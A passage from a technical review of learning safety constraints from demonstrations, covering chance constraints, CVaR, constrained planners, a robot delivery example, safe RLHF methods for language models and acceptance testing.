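The thesis requires only that ε be close to zero, but its exact value matters when a run barely exceeds the budget. With the grid's budget of 0.99, a run through one cell with a cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.01. With ε = 0.01, that run would score 0.45, almost as if it were half compliant. Bringing the score below 0.05 requires an ε under about 0.00002, which makes the slope tiny for runs further from the limit.

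As before, the practical version replaces the list of past policies with a weighted mixture. It changes the costs to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb P_{\text{mix}}(C>\beta)+w\,\max\big(0,\ \delta-\mathbb P_E(C\le\beta)\big).$$

The update rule in the thesis's main text has the wrong sign on the first term, so implementations should follow the pseudocode instead. The weight w is 15 for the grid, CartPole and highway tasks, but only 1 for the simulated robots. A weight of 1 protects the demonstrator only weakly, because once the mixture behaves like the demonstrator, raising the costs further increases the probability of violation equally in both terms, and the gain cancels the penalty.

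The gradient for the policy step also looks wrong. Gaurav adds two terms. The first adjusts the probability of each action according to whether its run complied, and the second follows the effect of the actions on the cost. Either term can estimate the whole gradient, so adding them seems to count the same effect twice. For a single action drawn from a normal distribution, the sum is exactly double the true gradient. The cost depends only on the state in every task except CartPole, so in those other tasks the second term would matter only if the software differentiated through the simulator.

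### A gap in the convergence proof

Gaurav states that the exact procedure, with finitely many possible policies, ends with a policy that generates the same runs as the demonstrator's. The proof supposes that the procedure has stopped at a different policy and then picks a constant cost for every step,

$$c'(s,a)=(\beta+\kappa)(1-\gamma),$$

with κ a small positive number. Over a run that never ends, this adds up to β + κ, so every past policy exceeds the limit in every run. The proof concludes that the learner could have ruled out all of them and therefore would not have stopped.

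But under this constant cost, the demonstrator's runs also cost β + κ, so the demonstrator never complies. The learner may consider only costs under which the demonstrator complies in at least a share δ of runs, so the proof relies on a cost function that the procedure forbids. The constant also fails on the grids, where runs have at most 50 steps, because there is no discounting and the factor 1 − γ is therefore zero.

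The argument can be repaired by assuming that the demonstrator's policy is the only best one under the true costs and that the learner's first cost function permits it. The planner could then have chosen the demonstrator's policy in every round, so every policy on the list earns at least as much reward. Any listed policy that differs from the demonstrator's must therefore break the true chance constraint. The learner could choose the true costs, under which all these policies exceed the permitted failure rate, and this gives the contradiction. The repaired argument covers the exact procedure but not the practical version, which uses a mixture.

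### What the experiments measured

Gaurav compared the two approaches on grid A from the earlier experiments, a new CartPole task, Ant and HalfCheetah. The comparison also included the uncertainty-aware method from Xu and Liu's *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Simulated agents produced the demonstrations, and each learner received the demonstrator's own β and δ. The table reports constraint error and visit distance, measured as before and averaged over five training runs.

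| Task | Constraint error: tightened | Direct | Xu and Liu | Visit distance: tightened | Direct | Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.37 | 1.24 | 0.57 | 4.07 |
| CartPole | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 4.86 | 3.10 | 3.04 |
| Ant | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 3.67 | 2.75 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 7.33 | 6.62 | 13.08 |

The direct method had a lower constraint error than the tightened budget on three of the four tasks, but only the CartPole result is clear. On the grid, the difference is about half a cell out of 49. On HalfCheetah, the tightened budget's error had a standard deviation of 0.15, about twice the difference between the methods. On CartPole, though, the direct method ran for 15 rounds and the tightened budget for 5. The planners also differed on every task but the grid, so the visit distances don't isolate the effect of the constraint.

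Gaurav then measured how often the final policies stayed within the limit. The ranges are standard deviations over the five training runs.

| Task | Required | Tightened budget | Direct | Xu and Liu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 60% | 86% ± 28 | 72% ± 6 | 0% |
| CartPole | 70% | 95% ± 2 | 71% ± 11 | 100% |
| Ant | 70% | 85% ± 3 | 72% ± 32 | 0% |
| HalfCheetah | 50% | 72% ± 37 | 61% ± 17 | 0% |

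The rule required only 70% of runs to comply. On CartPole, 95% complied under the tightened budget and 71% under the direct method. Gaurav concludes that the tightened budget makes the policy more conservative than necessary.

However, these figures measure compliance with each method's own learned costs, not with the true constraint. In the robot example, the tightened budget produced a learned cost of 1 per crossing. By that measure, 100% of the robot's runs comply, although it enters the zone exactly as often as the demonstrator. A high percentage can therefore result from low learned costs rather than careful behaviour. Xu and Liu's method scored 100% on CartPole, the one task where Gaurav reports that it failed to recover a constraint. The true costs are known for all four tasks, so scoring the same runs with them would show which policies were cautious.

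Gaurav also says that the final policies of both approaches always satisfy the learned chance constraint. The averages do, but the standard deviations show that some individual policies do not. If all five CartPole policies from the direct method had complied in at least 70% of runs, an average of 71% would allow a standard deviation of at most about 2 or 3 points, but the reported figure is 11. By the same reasoning, at least one policy violated the constraint with the direct method on Ant, and with the tightened budget on both the grid and HalfCheetah.

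### Conditional value at risk

Xu and Liu designed their method for a different kind of limit. *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the two quantities involved. The *value at risk* at level δ is the smallest cost that at least a share δ of runs do not exceed. A chance constraint is therefore the same as requiring

$$\mathrm{VaR}_\delta(C)\le\beta.$$

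The *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst 1 − δ share of runs. Suppose two robots each use 1 unit of energy in 90% of their runs. In the remaining 10%, the first uses 4 units and the second uses 40. Both satisfy "at most 3 units in 90% of runs" and have a value at risk of 1. Their CVaRs are 4 and 40, so only CVaR reflects how bad the failures are.

CVaR is never lower than the value at risk, so a limit on CVaR is stricter than a chance constraint with the same numbers. It is also never stricter than the tightened budget. The worst runs contribute (1 − δ) × CVaR to the average cost, and the other runs contribute at least zero, which gives

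$$\mathbb E_\pi[C]\le\beta(1-\delta)\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathrm{CVaR}_\delta(C)\le\beta\ \Longrightarrow\ \mathbb P_\pi(C\le\beta)\ge\delta.$$

The earlier system that uses 2 units in every run has a CVaR of 2, so it meets a limit of 3 but breaks the tightened budget.

Xu and Liu separate two sources of uncertainty. To handle randomness in the environment, they train a network to predict the whole distribution of a run's total cost, and the planner limits the CVaR of that distribution. To handle gaps in the data, they train one generator on the demonstrations and another on the current policy's runs, then add the generated runs to the training data. They also add a term to the constraint network's objective, meant to reduce its errors on unfamiliar behaviour.

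Xu and Liu tested the method on three grids where the environment replaced 1% of actions with random ones. Its policies broke the constraint in 13%, 9% and 34% of runs, while the lowest rates among four other methods were 33%, 19% and 45%. In a HalfCheetah test where the planner received the true constraint, limiting the average over the worst 25% of runs usually led to fewer violations than limiting the overall average. But Xu and Liu note that limiting the worst 25% sometimes made the agent too cautious to earn much reward.

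Gaurav ran Xu and Liu's method with value at risk as the limit instead of CVaR, and suggests this as a reason for its poor results. Xu and Liu say value at risk could easily fit into their framework, but they had not studied it. Their cost update also contains neither β nor δ. It lowers costs on the demonstrations and raises them on the policy's runs, but nothing in it keeps the demonstrator's total cost within a budget of 15 or 20. This may explain why compliance was either 0% or 100% in all five training runs on every task. Gaurav's results are therefore weak evidence against the method in the setting it was built for.

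Later papers that cite Xu and Liu have other aims. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* fits absolute limits, and Papadopoulos and Vouros estimate the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, not a permitted failure rate.

An earlier paper, *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020), presents a method that finds which constraints could explain the demonstrations, then uses that uncertainty to plan runs that satisfy the learned constraint with a chosen probability. Like the confidence level of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, this probability reflects uncertainty about the constraint rather than how often a run may break it.

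### Choosing δ

Gaurav lets the designer choose δ and advises a high value, though not so high that randomness in the environment makes it impossible to meet. Demonstrations can help with this choice only if someone can tell which of them broke the limit, and even then a wide range of values remains possible.

Suppose 15 of 50 demonstrations exceed the limit, which is the rate that δ = 0.7 allows. The exact 95% binomial confidence interval for the violation rate is 17.9% to 44.6%, so the demonstrator's long-run compliance could be anywhere from about 55% to 82%. Narrowing the estimate to within 5 percentage points either way would take about 320 demonstrations. Even a precise estimate may give only an upper bound on δ, because the demonstrator may violate the limit less often than the rule permits.

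If the costs are unknown, counting violations is circular because the learner uses δ to decide which demonstrations count as violations. In one experiment, Gaurav fitted the same CartPole demonstrations with δ set to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As δ rose, more of the cost map had low cost, but the policies still visited similar states to the demonstrator. Gaurav therefore treats all three cost maps as valid constraints.

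The highway recordings show the same effect. For the same drivers, the learned costly region did not overlap with their behaviour at δ = 0.9 but did at δ = 0.5, because the fit may then class up to half of the recorded runs as violations.

An error in δ can also change what the robot does. Suppose the demonstrator crosses the zone in 25% of its runs, and the user fits the chance constraint directly:

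| δ used for the fit | Crossings the learner may treat as violations | Robot's crossing rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | All | 40% |
| 0.75 | All | 25% |
| 0.9 | None | 100% |

With δ set to 0.9, the learner can't assign crossings a cost above the limit, because the demonstrator would then comply in only 75% of its runs. It has to assign them a cost within the limit, so the learned constraint no longer prohibits crossing. Even the correct value, δ = 0.75, can fail with a small dataset. If the true crossing rate is 25%, there is a 49% chance that 50 demonstrations will include 13 or more crossings, which is too many for δ = 0.75. The penalty in the practical version softens this cutoff but does not remove the problem.

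One remedy is to fit the costs with a lower δ and plan with the intended one. Here, a fit at 0.6 still puts crossings over the limit, and planning at 0.75 brings the robot back to 25%. The lower value also lets the learner mark harmless behaviour as a violation, so the user should check which demonstrations end up over the limit.

The risk threshold of McPherson and colleagues, described earlier, offers a way to infer a demonstrator's risk tolerance from the demonstrations. But *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* fixed the threshold at 25% for every state in its only experiment, so it did not test whether the method can recover that tolerance. On the experiment's grid, any threshold between 1.4% (the risk of a move past a forbidden cell) and 90% (the risk of a move aimed at it) permits the same moves around a single forbidden cell.

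Also, the threshold applies to a single stage, while δ applies to a whole run. To convert one into the other, the designer has to know how many risky moves a typical run contains.

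## Planning with a learned constraint and checking the result

Once the designer has chosen the form of the constraint and its budget, they need a planner that finds a good policy within it. Each form suits a different planner, and some planners have much stronger guarantees than others. But every guarantee applies only to the costs the planner is given, so if those costs are wrong, the robot can break the demonstrator's rule even when the planner meets its guarantee exactly.

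### Action filters for forbidden sets

The simplest planner for a forbidden set is an action filter. Like the safety filters described earlier, it blocks any action that could lead into the set or its backward reachable tube.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues designed a filter called MASE for costs that the system knows only approximately. For each action, it needs an estimated cost μ and an error margin Γ, and it permits the action only if

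$$\mu(s_t,a_t)+\Gamma(s_t,a_t)\le b_t,$$

where b_t is the limit at that step. With a limit of 0.4, the filter blocks an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.2, because the true cost could be 0.5.

If the next state has no permitted action, MASE makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty inversely proportional to the smallest error margin in that state. The penalty is therefore small early in training, when the margins are wide and many stops turn out to be unnecessary. MASE also recalculates old penalties as the margins narrow.

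If the margins contain all the true costs with a given probability, MASE avoids violations with at least that probability, even during training. The proof assumes that the emergency stop always works and that the best policy stays below the limit by some fixed amount. MASE also measures the true cost after every step and uses these measurements to narrow its margins. A robot that learned its constraint from demonstrations usually has no such measurements, so its margins stay as wide as they were after the demonstrations.

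Adding a filter to a finished policy can leave a robot stuck. A delivery robot trained without constraints heads for the short route through the prohibited zone, and the filter stops it at the edge. The closest permitted action may be to wait there indefinitely. If the filter is already active during training, the robot can learn to take the detour.

A designer could instead use an expected-cost planner with a budget of zero. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a cost limit of zero or below can lead to very poor reward.

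### Lagrangian methods for expected budgets

Expected budgets suit ordinary planners because averages add up:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[R]-\lambda\,\mathbb E_\pi[C]=\mathbb E_\pi[R-\lambda C].$$

For any fixed λ, the right-hand side is an ordinary reward to maximise. The Lagrangian method described earlier adjusts λ between rounds of planning. This method is convenient, but its guarantees are weak in practice. The survey by Wachi and colleagues lists no safety proof for the popular deep-learning versions, either during or after training. Every method it lists for fixed limits on each step has such a proof, under its own assumptions.

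The best policy under an expected budget may have to randomise, as it did for the delivery robot, but a planner that maximises R − λC usually returns a policy that always crosses or never crosses. If the designer saves only the last policy from training, the robot will do one or the other in every run. It is better to save both policies and choose the short route at random in 25% of runs.

The expected cost is also an average over starting positions. Sootla and colleagues trained two expected-cost planners to balance a simulated double pendulum. The policies favoured the task from some starting positions and safety from others. They met the limit on average, but some runs behaved much like those of an unconstrained planner. The simulation was deterministic, so randomness in the environment did not cause the uneven costs.

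### Carrying the remaining budget

For a per-run budget, the method of Sootla and colleagues tracks the remaining budget and changes the reward. The system receives its usual reward while some budget remains. After it exceeds the budget, it receives a fixed penalty at every step instead.

With an infinite penalty, even a small chance of overspending would make the expected loss infinite. Any policy with a finite expected loss must therefore keep every run within budget, ignoring runs of probability zero. In practice the penalty has to be finite, which brings back a trade-off. Suppose a route has a reward of 10 but overspends in 1% of runs, and a safe detour has a reward of 6. If overspending leads to a total penalty of n, the risky route is still more attractive when

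$$0.99\times10-0.01\,n>6,$$

that is, when n is below 390.

On the double pendulum, raising the penalty per step from 0 to 100 reduced the number of outlying runs with high costs, but penalties of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical difficulties. On a harder navigation task, a few of the method's runs still exceeded the limit, while the expected-cost planners exceeded it regularly. The method also doesn't prevent violations during training.

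Its main practical advantage is that the user can change the budget after training by changing the starting value of the remaining budget. Policies trained with a budget of 60 performed about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, although some runs overspent. Drawing a random budget between 5 and 100 for each training run improved compliance. Being able to change the budget is useful when demonstrations give only a range, because the user can start at the low end and raise it later without retraining.

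### Approximations for chance constraints

Most planners for chance constraints solve a stricter expected-cost problem, which can waste much of the allowance, as the earlier conversions showed. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose a method that can in principle limit the failure probability directly. Let V be the amount by which the share of unsafe runs exceeds the permitted share. At each update, the method takes the change in the policy's parameters that would improve reward fastest, and replaces it with the closest change ξ that satisfies

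$$\alpha V+\nabla V\cdot\xi+\frac{\beta'}{2}\lVert\xi\rVert^2\le0,$$

where α and β′ are positive settings. The second term predicts how the update will change the failure rate. If the policy is below its limit, V is negative and the update may use some of the spare allowance. If the policy is over the limit, the update has to reduce the failure rate.

Mestres and colleagues prove that if a policy starts out safe, any violation during training stays below a bound with high probability. The bound depends on the bias in the estimates and on a sampling error that shrinks as the number of simulated runs grows. By their formula, limiting the sampling error in the failure rate to one percentage point, with 95% confidence over 1,000 updates, takes roughly 200,000 runs per update. Estimating the gradient takes even more, and the requirement grows with the number of parameters. They acknowledge that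 their experiments don't meet these conditions.

In their experiments, Mestres and colleagues also replaced the chance constraint with a limit on a discounted sum of costs, because a yes-or-no result for each run tended to stall learning. The sum rises as the robot nears an unsafe state, as well as when it reaches one. Without discounting, the limit would imply the chance constraint through Boole's inequality, but discounting weakens the guarantee considerably. The humanoid robot made 50 decisions per second in 10-second runs, or 500 per run. With a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a 1% failure allowance over those 500 steps would guarantee only that the failure rate stays below about 30%.

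The method taught a humanoid robot to walk, squat and crawl, and a small drone to avoid obstacles. The policies transferred from simulation to the real machines without further training. On the squatting task, the method was safer than a Lagrangian planner and earned nearly the same reward. An ordinary planner with a safety penalty did about as well, but only with a suitable penalty weight. Mestres and colleagues found that this weight varied widely between tasks, and they had no clear way to choose it in advance. For the drone, raising the penalties made the ordinary planner's training unstable.

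### The delivery robot in other buildings

A constraint learned in one building may permit very different behaviour in another. The table shows how often the delivery robot crosses the zone as the zone's length or the reward for the short route changes.

| Constraint | Original building | Crossing takes one step | Crossing takes eight steps | Short route earns 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden set | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
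| Per-run budget of 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| At most 10% of runs may enter | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Expected budget of 1 | 25% | 100% | 12.5% | 25% |
| Penalty of 1 per step | Any share | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The expected budget keeps the average time in the zone at one step per run, so the robot crosses more often when crossings are short. The chance limit fixes the share of runs that enter the zone, so the average time there varies from 0.1 steps in the building with one-step crossings to 0.8 steps in the building with eight-step crossings.

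Which is better depends on the source of the harm. If fumes in the zone damage the robot a little at each step, the expected budget transfers sensibly. If the danger is that the robot startles someone as it enters, the number of entries matters more, and the expected budget becomes far too permissive when crossings are short.

Raising the reward for the short route to 50 changes the robot's behaviour only under the penalty. The short route is then worth 50 − 4 = 46, so the robot always crosses. Keeping the old crossing rate of 25% would require a penalty of 11 per unit of cost, which makes both routes worth 6 again. A Lagrangian planner would find this value automatically because it still has the budget. The other constraints permit the same policies as before, but one unit of expected budget is now worth 11 units of reward instead of 1, so exploiting any error in enforcing the limit gains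 the robot more reward.

If someone closes the detour, the robot can only cross the zone or decline the delivery. Declining has no reward and no cost. With a forbidden set or a per-run budget of 1, the robot declines every delivery. With the chance limit it makes 10% of deliveries, and with the expected budget it makes 25%. With a penalty of 1 it makes all of them, because crossing is still worth 6. The operator may prefer the robot to ask for help, but it can do so only if the designer includes that option.

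Under a per-run budget, the total traffic allowed in the zone also grows with the number of deliveries. An expected budget of one zone step per run allows 100 steps a day for 100 deliveries and 1,000 steps for 1,000 deliveries. If the original rule limited the zone's total daily traffic, the designer should treat the whole day as one run.

### Errors in the learned costs

Suppose the learned cost of a zone step differs from its true cost of 1, while the budget and the limit both stay at 1. The crossing rates then become:

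| Learned cost per zone step | Expected budget of 1 | Per-run budget of 1 | At most 10% of runs may cost more than 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the expected budget, an error in the learned costs causes a proportional error in the average cost. When the learned costs are half their true size, the robot crosses in 50% of its runs, and its true average cost is 2. The planner calculates an average of 1 from the learned costs, so it reports that the robot is within budget.

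Under the per-run budget and the chance limit, however, halving the costs has no effect, because a crossing still costs 2 and exceeds the limit. At a quarter of the true cost, a crossing costs exactly 1 and counts as compliant, so the robot crosses every time. Both forms tolerate moderate errors but can fail completely when an error moves a common type of run across the limit.

The scale error has no effect if the user also sets the budget to the demonstrator's average learned cost. With costs at half size, that average is 0.5, and the robot again crosses in 25% of its runs. The error causes problems when the budget comes from another source, such as a contract that states it in true units.

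Local errors in a learned constraint can be worse than a general error of scale, because a planner may send every run through a single gap. Suppose 20 parallel aisles lead through a forbidden zone, and the learner has an independent 5% chance of missing each one. The probability that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, even though it marks 95% of the aisles correctly on average. Under an expected budget, the planner may likewise send every run through an aisle with a learned cost of zero.

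False alarms are most harmful when the learned constraint is a forbidden set. If the learner wrongly forbids one cell that every detour passes through, the robot has no permitted route. With an expected budget of 1, the same mistake might give that cell a cost of 1, so the robot could still make every delivery, but the detour would use the entire budget. A positive budget can therefore tolerate a small false alarm, but may then leave no room for the exceptions it was meant to allow.

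An error margin like the one in MASE reduces the risk from costs that are too low. If the learned cost per step is 0.5 with a margin of 0.5, the planner can use a cost of 1, and the robot crosses in 25% of its runs instead of 50%. This works only if the margin is large enough in the places where the planner would send the robot. Demonstrations provide the least information about those places because the demonstrators avoided them.

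### Averaging harm across prompts

Language models are an example of what an average limit can allow when runs differ greatly. Developers often train these models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce answers with higher predicted reward.

In 2023 Dai and colleagues introduced Safe RLHF, which separates helpfulness from harm. A reward model r scores how helpful an answer y to a prompt x is, and a cost model c scores how harmful it is. Human comparisons and safety labels take the place of demonstrations. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the objective as

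$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{x,y}[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{x,y}[c(x,y)]\le d,$$

where d is the safety threshold. This is an expected-cost constraint in which each answer is one run, and training enforces it with the Lagrangian method. The average covers all prompts as well as all answers to them.

The costs can also be negative. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), the training labels are +1 for unsafe answers and −1 for safe ones, and the cost model learns to give its scores the matching sign. A clearly safe answer can therefore have a large negative cost.

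Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for when very safe answers offset unsafe ones in an average. In their example, a model answers one prompt at a cost of −10 and another at a cost of 5. The average of −2.5 meets a limit of zero, but the second answer is still unsafe, and the extra safety of the first does not help the person who wrote the second prompt.

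Peng and colleagues replace each cost c with max(c, 0), so the negative costs of safe answers can no longer offset the positive costs of harmful ones. A limit of zero on the average cost then requires every answer to have zero cost, as it does for a forbidden set.

During training, RePO divides each batch into safe and unsafe answers. It trains the model for helpfulness alone on safe answers, and for helpfulness minus λ times harm on unsafe ones. λ grows with the average adjusted cost and, unlike an ordinary Lagrangian weight, never falls. But λ has a maximum, so in practice the penalty is finite and RePO doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe.

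The experiments tested the method on two small language models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. SACPO, one of the comparison methods, also limits average harm but learns from preferences without a reinforcement learning step.

| Model and training | Average cost | Safe according to cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, before safety training | 6.2 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca, Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
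| Alpaca, SACPO | −8.3 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca, RePO | −13.9 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama, before safety training | 7.5 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama, Safe RLHF | −6.9 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama, SACPO | 4.1 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama, RePO | −12.4 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Alpaca's average cost far below the limit of zero, but the same cost model classified 9.4% of its answers as unsafe. With RePO, the share was 3.9%. By the reward model's scores, RePO also made both models slightly more helpful, while Safe RLHF made them less helpful.

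GPT-4, a separate language model, classified far more answers as unsafe than the cost model did. Part of the difference may come from the prompts, because the two scored different test sets. But the cost model also guided RePO's training, so it isn't an independent measure of safety. For Alpaca, Safe RLHF also ranked above SACPO according to the cost model but below it according to GPT-4.

### Limits on individual answers

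*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) applies the remaining-budget method to generating a single answer. Each new token (piece of text) is an action, and the state is the prompt, the answer so far and the remaining safety budget. The paper's system, InferenceGuard, leaves the language model unchanged. It uses a small additional network, trained on the model's internal state, to predict which possible continuations will lead to a good answer within the budget.

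Their theorem extends the guarantee that Sootla and colleagues proved for an infinite penalty to the text of each answer. The theorem covers an exact solution, but the practical system searches a limited number of continuations and relies on learned scores, so it can still give unsafe answers. In the experiments, 91.04% of answers were safe for Alpaca-7B and 100% for Beaver-7B-v3.

The theorem also requires nonnegative costs, for the same reason the earlier energy budget did. A cost model like the one in Safe RLHF can produce negative scores, so anyone using such a model with the theorem should first set the negative scores to zero.

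Other recent methods still limit some form of average cost but strengthen the guarantee or focus on the worst cases. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. It adds a probabilistic guarantee, but the limit still applies only to the average.

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 method that applies conditional value at risk to rewards, maximising the average reward of the worst answers to each prompt. This discourages rare bad answers to a prompt that usually gets good ones. But like a penalty, it sets no limit that an auditor could check.

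Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare a model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. They aim for *stochastic dominance*, which means that at every percentile the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's. They report that their method produces fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF while keeping helpfulness competitive, and that it is more robust on HarmBench, a set of test prompts from outside the training data.

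The constraint they train with is weaker than dominance, however. It adds up the improvements over the reference model across all percentiles and requires the total to exceed a threshold κ:

$$\int_0^1\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q)-Q_{\text{new}}(q)\big)\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa.$$

Here Q(q) is the cost at percentile q. The formula ignores percentiles where the new model is worse. Suppose every answer from the reference model costs 1, while the new model's answers cost 0 in 90% of cases and 20 in the rest. The total improvement is 0.9, which satisfies a threshold of 0.5 even though the average cost has doubled and the worst tenth of answers are twenty times as harmful. Chittepu and colleagues also offer a version that gives more weight to improvements at high percentiles, but it still doesn't penalise deterioration. A check for dominance should therefore look at the percentiles where costs rose.

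### Acceptance checks

Before deployment, someone should label violations in test runs without using the learned costs. The labels can come from people who know the rule or from a sensor that wasn't used in training. GPT-4 partly filled this role for Peng and colleagues. But a language model can also misjudge harm, so people should check a sample of its labels.

Scoring each run with both the learned costs and the labels helps locate the fault. If the robot stays within its budget under the learned costs but the labels show too many violations, the learned constraint is probably wrong. If the robot exceeds its budget under the learned costs, the planner has failed to enforce the constraint. If the labels show almost no violations but the robot gives up much more reward than the demonstrator did, the constraint may forbid too much.

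The number of test runs determines how many violations the check can permit. Suppose the rule allows violations in 10% of runs and the tester wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a robot that exceeds this rate. With 100 runs, the robot may have no more than 4 violations. With 300 runs, it may have up to 21. A robot with a true violation rate of 10% will almost always fail either test, while one with a true rate of 5% will pass the 300-run test about 95% of the time. The designer should therefore plan for a rate well below the limit.

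When a budget limits expected cost, the average from a small test can miss rare but severe failures. A failure with a cost of 1,000 that occurs once in 1,000 runs adds 1 to the true average, and the delivery robot's entire budget is 1. But 100 test runs have about a 90% chance of containing no such failure. Sootla and colleagues ran each saved policy 100 times and plotted the outliers as well as the average. Testers can do the same, and should also search for situations that might produce high costs.

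Testers should also look at results for each starting position or type of prompt. If 5% of a language model's answers are unsafe, every prompt may have a 5% chance of an unsafe answer, or the model may always answer 5% of prompts unsafely, so that anyone who sends one of those prompts gets an unsafe answer. Testers can tell these cases apart by sampling many answers to each prompt.

Varying the reward and the crossing length, which helped to identify the demonstrator's constraint, can also test the finished system. If the robot crosses more often as the reward rises, it is probably treating the cost as a penalty. Varying the crossing length tests whether the chosen form of constraint matches what people want. The people responsible for the rule should see the new crossing rates before deployment, especially if the robot enters the zone in every run when the crossing is short.

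Testers can look for forbidden states that the learned constraint misses by placing a large reward in each region that it allows but no demonstrator entered, then planning again. Someone who knows the rule can inspect the new routes. To look for false alarms, testers can close the usual routes one at a time and see whether the robot refuses a delivery that a person could make safely. Both tests need the strongest planner available, because a weak one may miss a gap in the constraint that a better planner would exploit after deployment.
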